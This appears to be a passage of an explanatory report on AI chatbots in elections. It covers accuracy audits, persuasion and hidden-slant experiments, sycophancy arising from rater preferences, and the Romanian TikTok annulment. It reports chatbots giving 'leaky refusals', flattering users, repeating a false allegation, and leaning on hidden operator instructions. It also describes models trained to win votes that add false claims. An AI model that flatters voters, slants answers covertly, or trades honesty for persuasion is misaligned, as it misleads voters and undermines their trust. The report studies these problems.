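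A test closer to polling day found a similar rate of error. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned an audit of seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that, in the October results, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could have misled a voter. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. ISD also found ChatGPT's model more accurate than Claude's.

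If 80 of every 1,000 adults used a chatbot for election information, as Pew's survey suggests, and each asked one question about how to vote, about 5 would get an answer that could mislead them. Some of them would check the answer before acting on it. But some users would ask several questions, which would raise their chance of getting a misleading answer, and the estimate doesn't count people who read only the summaries above search results.

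### Why do the error rates range from zero to 40 per cent?

In early 2026, States United's *AI and Elections* found no factual errors at all in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. Forum AI found at least one in almost 40 per cent of answers from eight models. These and the other main results of the year measure different things:

| Audit in 2026 | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
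|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | How to vote, who is standing | A claim shown to be false | 0% |
| ISD, June | How to vote in ten states | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| ISD, June | How to vote in ten states | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Brennan Center, published August | Election conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| IFPG, October | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
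| IFPG, October | How to vote | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Forum AI, before the election | Candidates and how to vote | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

ISD and IFPG asked similar questions, counted similar errors and got similar results. The agreement is partly luck, because ISD chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, where it expected more mistakes.

Measuring reliability by the share of answers with at least one error penalises long answers. If each factual claim has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. With 25 claims the chance is about 40 per cent, although the error rate per claim is the same. The measure also counts errors that may be trivial for the person asking. When Forum AI asked why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North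 Carolina, Claude credited him with another man's career as a school superintendent, a mistake that would not stop anyone from voting.

Forum AI's figures could be even higher when it combined several kinds of flaw. An earlier study, from May 2026, found factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of election answers but said that 90 per cent "failed". Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains that answers could also fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

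States United's finding of zero errors needs just as much care to interpret. Partway through its test, Google replaced many of its written summaries of election topics with lists of links, which contain no statements that could be false. ChatGPT kept writing full answers without a detected error, so its improvement on the previous autumn's 8.2 per cent error rate is more informative. But when asked who was running for governor, it left out declared candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers, and States United did not count those omissions as errors.

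Some failures would not show up in any of these counts. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI*, a reporter describes asking Claude about a California ballot measure on campaign finance, which Claude summarized as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Both descriptions may be true, but which one a voter reads could matter more than a wrong date in a candidate's biography.

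### Did the auditors test what voters use?

Several audits used an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send questions directly to a model. An API makes it practical to ask thousands of questions in the same way, but it may lack the system prompt, filters and election safeguards of the company's own app. In 2024 Meta called the AI Democracy Projects' findings "meaningless" because the researchers had tested a model meant for developers. Meta said that when it put the same questions to its public chatbot, most answers directed users to official information.

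Anthropic made a similar objection to IFPG's audit, telling NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar. That comparison was internal, so outsiders can't verify it, just as they can't verify what Meta said about the 2024 test.

In ISD's audit, analysts typed questions into Meta's public chatbot by hand because Meta has no comparable API, and used APIs for the other five models. Meta's chatbot gave accurate and complete answers in English least often, 61 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for OpenAI's model. The two methods differ too much to rank the models fairly, but a consumer app evidently does not guarantee good answers.

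On some questions the app clearly behaves differently from the bare model. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) had 160 people in states with close Senate races send questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Of the answers to people who asked for voting advice before the election, 78 per cent cited Democracy Works, a nonpartisan source of voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. An audit of the bare model could miss these citations. Where the two kinds of test disagree, tests in real accounts are the better guide to what voters see, though most audits of factual accuracy have not used them.

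Companies also fix the answers that auditors show them. Google told NPR that the false-premise questions in another test were "rare" and that it had already updated some responses. Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the queries NPR had shared with the company. These fixes help users who ask those exact questions, but they are not evidence that similar questions now get better answers, so a later test needs new questions.

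### Old conspiracy theories and new rumours

Chatbots that get details wrong can still be right about larger disputes. Researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots to agree. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that 32.5 per cent of their responses contained a factual error and 34.7 per cent had a citation problem. But every chatbot disputed every theory, including claims that voting machines were rigged.

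Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, had expected the chatbots to give in to flattery and pressure. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that they often praised the user's patriotism and then contradicted the theory, an approach he believes persuades suspicious people better than scorn. He also said that many of the broken links had led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. ISD found similar resistance, with chatbots refuting 91 per cent of its loaded English questions and affirming about 1 per cent.

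Chatbots can most easily answer questions about famous false theories, because they can draw on repeated debunking by journalists and officials. Late in the campaign, a clip that had probably been altered with AI contained a false allegation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the allegation. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had published their findings, the tools cited them. Microsoft said that little reliable information had existed at the time of the first query. That is a fair explanation, but voters may encounter a late rumour before fact-checkers have published their findings. The Brennan Center also found that most chatbots were poor at recognising AI-generated images, including some produced by their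 own companies' tools.

### Compared with what?

A voter who distrusts a chatbot will usually rely on a search engine or her own memory, and those are sometimes wrong too. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search tools using 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Chatbots corrected the false claim about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Search engines and the AI summaries above their results both failed to challenge it more often than chatbots did.

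The test favored search engines. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, but a page of search results failed only if all the relevant links contained false information. A page with one accurate link out of ten passed, even though a user might have opened the others. So the chatbots' advantage is probably real for claims of this kind, although 30 questions are too few to measure it precisely.

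The accuracy of each answer matters less than what people learn from the chatbot. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants first rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. The result held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

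Participants also gave their views before doing any research, and they knew more after using a chatbot than they had from memory alone. AISI's survey found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election, and the trial gives little reason to think this made them less informed. But the trial covered political issues, where a person can be roughly right. A voter who is wrong about a deadline by a day can lose her vote, and an average gain in knowledge could hide a few such errors. The sessions were also short and took place in one country with a handful of models.

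### Asking whom to vote for

In October 2026, Yale researchers observed about 2,500 adults in 35 states with Senate races as they asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini their own questions. All of them used chatbots at least once a week. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that most asked for basic information such as candidates' names, but 36 per cent asked for help in choosing a candidate. When users asked a chatbot to choose without describing their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT suggested a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini in between.

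The Princeton team, by contrast, found that before the election ChatGPT named one candidate as the better match in only 2 of 576 answers to messages that mentioned a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked for advice. The most likely reason for the difference is that Princeton sent fixed questions, whereas Yale's participants could explain themselves over several turns and answer the chatbot's questions. An audit based on single messages may therefore greatly understate how often ChatGPT recommends candidates.

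NPR's reporters posed as voters in New York and asked five chatbots for a recommendation, and all five declined. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list of, for example, the most left-leaning candidates, every chatbot except Gemini supplied one. Tim Chambers, who led IFPG's research, calls these "leaky refusals" because the chatbot states a rule against recommending candidates and then gives the user much the same thing as a recommendation.

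When a voter sets out her priorities and asks which candidate fits them, the task is clear, and a chatbot can serve her well by recommending a good match. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center disagrees, arguing that chatbots should only explain where candidates stand and show their sources. Some countries have settled the question by law. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) describes a study by the campaign group Ekō, which found that four chatbots spread misinformation and recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 election, in breach of the country's electoral rules.

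The Yale study measured neither the accuracy of the matches nor their political bias, so it is unknown whether they are any good. Other tests have found political slants, and there are further reasons for doubt. A chatbot cannot match a voter with a candidate it omits, and ChatGPT cut long lists of candidates short in early 2026, though those lists came from crowded fields before the primaries. Chatbots also have less material to compare when candidates are less prominent. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginian voter asks about immigration, and ChatGPT lists several of the sitting senator's positions but notes that it found less detail on her challenger.

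### The price of refusing

The obvious safeguard is for a chatbot to decline election questions and send voters to an official site. OpenAI promised in January 2024 to direct people with such questions to CanIVote.org, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that none of the GPT-4 answers collected for the AI Democracy Projects mentioned it. Google said it would restrict which election queries its chatbot would answer.

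In February 2026, Google switched from written summaries to lists of links, which gave voters less guidance. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, and 55.6 per cent of them had mentioned a state's official election site. The new format contained nine words of text and never recommended an official site. It offered more links, 9.6 on average compared with 3.7, but voters had to work out which ones to trust. When States United asked Google's AI about the change, the answer mentioned both accuracy and revenue, though a chatbot's account of its maker's motives is poor evidence.

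Refusing to answer election questions and linking to the official site instead is safer only if enough people follow the link. Suppose that a chatbot's answers mislead 6 per cent of those who ask, that the official site is always right, and that people who do not visit it rely on memory and are wrong 20 per cent of the time. If half follow the link, 10 per cent of all who asked end up misinformed. Refusing leaves fewer people misinformed than answering only if more than 70 per cent visit the site. That threshold rises as chatbots become more accurate, so a safeguard that made sense in 2024 could do harm later.

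A chatbot can also answer the question and point to the official source. When people asked ChatGPT for their nearest polling place, which depends on their address, it mentioned a state election site in 88.2 per cent of answers, but it did so in only 33.6 per cent of answers to other questions. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that chatbots also admit uncertainty when a rule has changed recently or depends on circumstances, because many of the wrong answers they collected sounded certain.

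These safeguards need upkeep between national elections. ChatGPT had cited Democracy Works in 78 per cent of its answers to people who asked for voting advice, but it cited the group in none of them when the Princeton team repeated its questions about a week after the vote. OpenAI may have decided that people no longer needed a voting guide once the polls had closed. But ISD warns that partnerships built around national elections leave gaps in primaries, local contests and off-year elections, when voters still have deadlines to meet and fewer researchers are checking the answers.

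## Can a chatbot change votes, and whose interests would it serve?

A chatbot can get every name and date right and still influence a voter through the arguments it presents. Researchers have tested this in two kinds of trial. In the first, instructed persuasion, they tell the chatbot to change people's minds, as a campaign might. In the second, unrequested slant, people ask for information or help with a task, and the chatbot favors one side in its answers without telling them. An operator that wanted to influence its own users would be more likely to use slant.

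### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American trial had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* Each person stated a preference between the candidates, talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then stated a preference again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful, rely on facts and acknowledge the person's views.

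On a 100-point scale, the chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. A preference can move by a few points without changing a vote, so Lin and colleagues also asked whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival:

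| Election | Candidate | Extra support, in percentage points | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

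These figures overstate what a single chatbot achieved, because they compare two groups that were pushed in opposite directions. The American chatbots raised support for Harris by 2.1 points and for Trump by 1.4 between the start and end of the conversation. All of these figures measure stated intentions, and the researchers did not check how anyone voted. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump.

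The American chatbots' main effects were winning over opponents and raising supporters' stated likelihood of voting. That likelihood rose by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one.

About a third of the persuasive effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

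### More claims, less accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examines which features make a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

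A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Using information about the individual user added about 0.4 points, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring messages to each voter. The later stages of training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect.

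The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, much as a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. This made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted to influence voters would therefore not need a large AI company's cooperation.

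Of eight persuasion strategies, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with other instructions. But only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78 per cent without it. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* suggests that a speaker who must keep making factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones.

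False claims seem to be a by-product of this method, not what makes it persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimated that choosing the model, instructions and training for maximum persuasion shifted opinions by 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The average condition shifted opinions by 9.4 points, with 16 per cent of claims inaccurate.

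The errors can also favour one side. Science News reports that right-leaning chatbots gave more misinformation than left-leaning ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge, even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

### Against debaters and canvassers

Later experiments tested whether skilled people could be as persuasive as AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and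 competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. It narrowed the gap slightly, though this could be due to chance.

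Speed and length explain most of the AI's advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Spoken debates or doorstep conversations might therefore give a different result.

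Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Voters would therefore have trouble protecting themselves from a persuasive chatbot, and would depend heavily on the company that trains and instructs it.

The advantage extended to behaviour. In a final experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Donations are better evidence than survey answers that these conversations can affect what people do, though giving away a few pence is not the same as changing a vote.

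### Slant that users did not ask for

People who know that a chatbot supports one candidate can discount what it says. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested what happens when people aren't told about the bias. They gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it lean liberal or conservative for some participants and left it neutral for the rest.

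In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and the chatbot commented on their plans. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

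The effect therefore crossed party lines, but the results for the obscure topics were less uniform. The conservative chatbot did not make Republicans more favourable to conservative proposals than the neutral one did, perhaps because they already agreed with those proposals. On liberal proposals, even the neutral chatbot moved people to the left, and the liberal one moved them no further.

Only 54 per cent of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised that it was biased, and those who did were influenced about as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less susceptible, but neither this comparison nor the one between people who noticed the bias and those who did not was randomised.

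The three chatbots used much the same rhetorical techniques but emphasised different themes. The conservative one repeatedly stressed security, and the liberal one fairness. An audit that checks only for false statements would miss this difference, because a chatbot can stress the needs of veterans or schools without making a factual error.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect on people's own writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. Its suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and their answers to a later survey. The question does not divide people neatly by party, so the result cannot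 show whether such an assistant would move partisans against their own side.

In both experiments, the researchers deliberately made the slant strong. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions in a political quiz, while the liberal one answered every question. Commercial chatbots usually lean less openly. In the British AI Security Institute's trial, people who researched political claims with ordinary chatbots ended up with much the same beliefs as people who used a search engine. Slant can influence users, but it is still uncertain how much it does so at the levels found in popular products.

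### Three interests in one answer

The operator can most directly slant a chatbot toward its own interests, because it trains the model and writes its instructions. xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt show that some operators use that power. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that when rival campaigns use the same model, its supplier could also favor one of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Giving both campaigns equal access would not prevent this. A hidden slant of this kind is a conflict of interest when users expect neutral help.

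Advertisers, by contrast, want to sell something. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT, it promised to label them and keep them separate from the answers. It also said advertisers would not influence the answers and no adverts would appear near sensitive subjects, including politics. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would carry no adverts. Both companies set these policies themselves and can change them.

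Users can fairly easily recognise a labelled advert beside an answer, but they would find it much harder to detect payment that changed the answer itself, because they would have no other version to compare it with. The same is true of commercial ties that nobody calls advertising, such as OpenAI's partnerships with media outlets that GPT often cites.

The third interest is the user's own wish to be agreed with. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of sample answers, and people tend to like answers that support what they already think. Suppose that a model drafts two answers at a time, that a rater picks the one she prefers, and that the company trains the model to imitate the winners. If a share *p* of the drafts flatter the rater, and she prefers the flattering draft with probability *q* when only one of the two flatters her, the share of flattering answers among the winners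 is

*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*.

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are flattering, and the second covers pairs in which only one is. If half of the drafts are flattering at the start and *q* is only 0.6, the share rises to 55 per cent after one round of training, 60 per cent after two and about 89 per cent after ten. A mild preference among raters therefore leads the model to flatter most of the time, although nobody asked for flattery. Real training also rewards accuracy and other qualities, which can limit this effect.

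In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a specification failure, since the ratings were meant as a proxy for helpfulness. But if an operator keeps the flattery because users enjoy it and come back, any harm to other people is an externality. An example is the harm done when a user votes based on a mistaken belief that the chatbot confirmed.

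Flattery is unlikely to convert anyone to another party, but it could make people more certain of a choice they have already made and more likely to vote. Lin and colleagues' results on turnout are consistent with this, although their chatbots were instructed to campaign and did more than agree with users. Some evidence suggests that companies can limit the problem. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots praised users who believed election conspiracy theories but still disputed every theory.

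### Training a model to win votes

A campaign or an advertiser might go further and train a model on the messages that win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. In the election task, a model wrote two campaign statements based on the biography of a real congressional candidate. GPT-4o-mini played twenty voters, who each picked the statement they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the statements that most voters had chosen. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments.

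Trained models won between 52.4 and 54.9 per cent of contests against their untrained versions, where 50 per cent would be a tie. They also made more false claims, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The share of statements that GPT-4o classified as containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for Llama and, depending on the training method, from 5.7 to 7.0 or 7.2 per cent for Qwen. Populist language was already common and became more common after training.

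In a similar sales task, training Llama on customers' choices and comments raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. El and Zou call trading honesty for competitive success in this way "Moloch's Bargain". It resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a teacher paid by test scores, because the training rewards votes or sales but not honesty.

The paper's best-known figures make the effect sound larger and simpler than it was. Its abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation from Qwen. The 22.3 per cent is also a relative increase, and Qwen produced only about one extra misleading statement in every 80.

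The finding on false claims also depended on how the simulated voters were described. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described by age, income and other demographic traits instead of by biographies. The trained models still won more votes, and populist language rose by an average of 19.3 per cent. But disinformation rose slightly in three of the four cases and fell in the fourth, so the average change was zero.

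Only one test of the models' success involved real people. They judged Llama's sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. This supports using the simulation to predict shoppers' preferences, but real voters might recognise and punish a false claim that simulated voters accept. Some companies also restrict the use of their models for election campaigning. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on the election task, the company's system rejected the job.

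### Would this work on ordinary voters?

Participants in all of these trials had volunteered and were usually paid, so they were probably more attentive than most voters would be. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. That suggests some interest, but only among people who had already joined a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves doubt that many people would keep up long, fact-filled political discussions in ordinary life. The effects in points are therefore better evidence of what a conversation can do than of its average effect across an electorate.

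The effects also fade. One month after the *Science* experiment, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decline seems to slow. If the shift had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, almost nothing would have remained by then, but about a seventh did. The comparison is rough, because the models and issues differed, and the remaining shift could be as small as 0.4 points. A conversation in the last week of a campaign would evidently matter far more than one several months earlier.

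Opposing messages might cancel each other out. Lin and colleagues' participants each heard only one side, whereas a campaign exposes voters to both. If people had talked to both American chatbots and the effects had simply added up, the gap between Harris and Trump would have moved by less than a point. This possible cancellation is a strong objection to the idea that persuasive AI must favour one party, provided that both parties can use it equally well. The objection is weaker against slant in a single popular chatbot, because no rival takes part in the user's conversation. And when both campaigns train their models to win, voters still hear false claims from each side, even if the effects on the vote cancel out.

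Few people seek out a chatbot to argue with about politics, but persuaders can contact voters themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Many recipients will ignore such messages, and platforms can block some senders, so persuaders may be limited more by access to voters than by how persuasive their AI is. Knowing that the persuader is a machine does not fully protect voters. In Lin and colleagues' trials, an AI changed some participants' minds even though they knew it would try to persuade them.

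Unrequested slant reaches people who aren't seeking an argument, such as those who ask a chatbot to explain a ballot measure or compare two candidates. In the Yale study of the 2026 midterms, 36 per cent of participants asked for help in choosing. Each answer may have only a small effect, but a person can ask such questions all year. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make it grow.

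## Has platform AI ever decided an election?

A feed or chatbot decides an election only if it changes enough votes to account for the winner's lead. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Romania's 2024 presidential election comes closest, because the Constitutional Court annulled it partly over how one candidate's campaign spread on TikTok.

### What proof would require

Proving that platform AI decided an election would require three numbers from that election: the share of voters exposed to the ranking or the slanted answers (*e*), the net share of those voters who switched sides as a result (*s*), and the winning margin. In a two-candidate race, the margin changes by 2*es* because each switch moves a vote from one side to the other.

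Suppose that 5 million people vote and a feed exposes 10 per cent of them to material favouring one candidate. If 3 per cent of those 500,000 people switch, 15,000 voters change sides and the margin moves by 30,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The feed would decide a race closer than that and no other. Small changes in the assumptions matter a good deal:

| Assumption | Voters affected | Change in margin | In points |
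|---|---|---|---|
| 10% exposed, 3% of them switch | 15,000 | 30,000 | 0.6 |
| Half the exposure | 7,500 | 15,000 | 0.3 |
| Rival messages win back two-thirds of the switchers | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Turnout only, all on one side | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0.3 |
| Turnout only, exposed people split 60–40 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 0.06 |

In the last two rows, the feed brings out 15,000 people who would have stayed at home, and nobody changes sides. Each new voter adds one vote to a side without taking one from the opponent. If the new voters split 60–40, most of their votes cancel out.

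A switching rate of 3 per cent is a high estimate for a feed. Even a six-minute conversation with a chatbot built to persuade raised support for the American candidates in 2024 by only about 1 or 2 points.

Election officials publish the margin of victory, but usually only the operator knows how many people saw which content. The feed's effect on votes is even harder to establish, because it depends on how the same people would have voted with a different feed, which even the operator cannot know without an experiment.

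### Romania, 2024

Romania elects its president in two rounds, and the two leading candidates go through to the second unless one wins a majority in the first. Exit polls on 24 November 2024 put the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, first with 25 per cent and Călin Georgescu, an independent who opposed Romania's membership of NATO, third with 16 per cent. But Georgescu came first in the count with 2,120,401 votes (22.94 per cent), according to BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024), a report by a Bulgarian and Romanian network of fact-checkers and researchers. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right reformist, came second with 1,772,500 and Ciolacu third with 1,769,760.

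Georgescu had not taken part in any televised debates. Romania's domestic intelligence service, SRI (2024), cites polls that put him below 1 per cent at the start of November and at 10.6 per cent just before the vote. SRI attributes the rise to a TikTok campaign that used both recommendation algorithms and paid promotion. According to SRI, the campaign began with a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before election day.

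President Klaus Iohannis declassified this note and several others on 4 December. According to the notes, a TikTok user called "bogpr" had given more than €1 million to people on the platform. Agerpres (2024), the Romanian news agency, reports that TikTok confirmed a smaller sum, $381,000, paid in the month to 24 November to users who were promoting Georgescu. Other influencers received money through FameUp, a marketplace for online promotion. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing. The notes suggested that a state was behind the operation. *Romania* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, observes that they pointed to Russia without naming it.

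On 2 December the Constitutional Court validated the first round, after a recount found no fraud. Four days later, with voting in the second round already under way abroad, it unanimously annulled the whole election. The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) summarises the Constitutional Court's reasons: one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion through platforms' algorithms, his material lacked the labels that electoral law required, and his declared spending of zero was not credible. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, adds that the Constitutional Court found he had received preferential treatment on social media. The court found that rules had been broken but did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed, so its ruling does not show that TikTok decided the first round.

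Critics attacked both the procedure and the evidence. Lasconi, who had reached the second round herself, called the ruling illegal. In Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), the legal scholar Bianca Selejan-Gutan calls the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning", though she also describes gaps in the law that forced the judges to interpret their own powers. She points out that the court had not asked for the intelligence material before its first decision. Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost on a point of law, so the judges there never weighed the evidence about TikTok. The right to free elections that he invoked covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one.

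### What TikTok found, and who paid

On 6 December TikTok (2024) said it had found only one network focused on promoting Georgescu, with 78 accounts and 1,781 followers, run from inside Romania. On 17 December it reported another, with 4,453 accounts operating from Turkey, and by 7 January it had banned 22,764 more accounts that it linked to this second network. The second network's total of 27,217 accounts is close to the intelligence service's 25,000, but nobody has established that the two lists overlap.

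TikTok's description also differs from the official one. The larger network mainly promoted AUR, a far-right party whose leader, George Simion, was running against Georgescu. Its accounts posted comments instead of videos and had about three followers each. A customer TikTok could not identify had paid a seller of fake engagement to run it. If a feed counts comments as signs of interest, they can raise the ranking of other people's videos even when the commenting accounts have no followers.

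The campaign's money appears to have come from more than one source. According to OSW, the declassified documents named Bogdan Peșchir, the owner of an IT company, as having spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok, roughly the sum they attributed to "bogpr". Another part of the campaign used a hashtag meaning "balance and verticality", under which influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had originally paid for this part. The New York Times, as quoted in a reader's comment on Verfassungsblog's article, suggested that the party may have wanted to draw votes away from another far-right candidate. If so, a mainstream party helped cause the surprise result that led to the annulment.

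The same New York Times passage says the published documents contained no evidence of a Russian role, only comparisons with Russian interference elsewhere. BROD describes separate investigations that found Russia-linked accounts and websites promoting Georgescu on Telegram, X and Facebook. That is evidence of Russian support for him, but it does not show that Russia directed or paid for the TikTok campaign.

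### Did the ranking produce the result?

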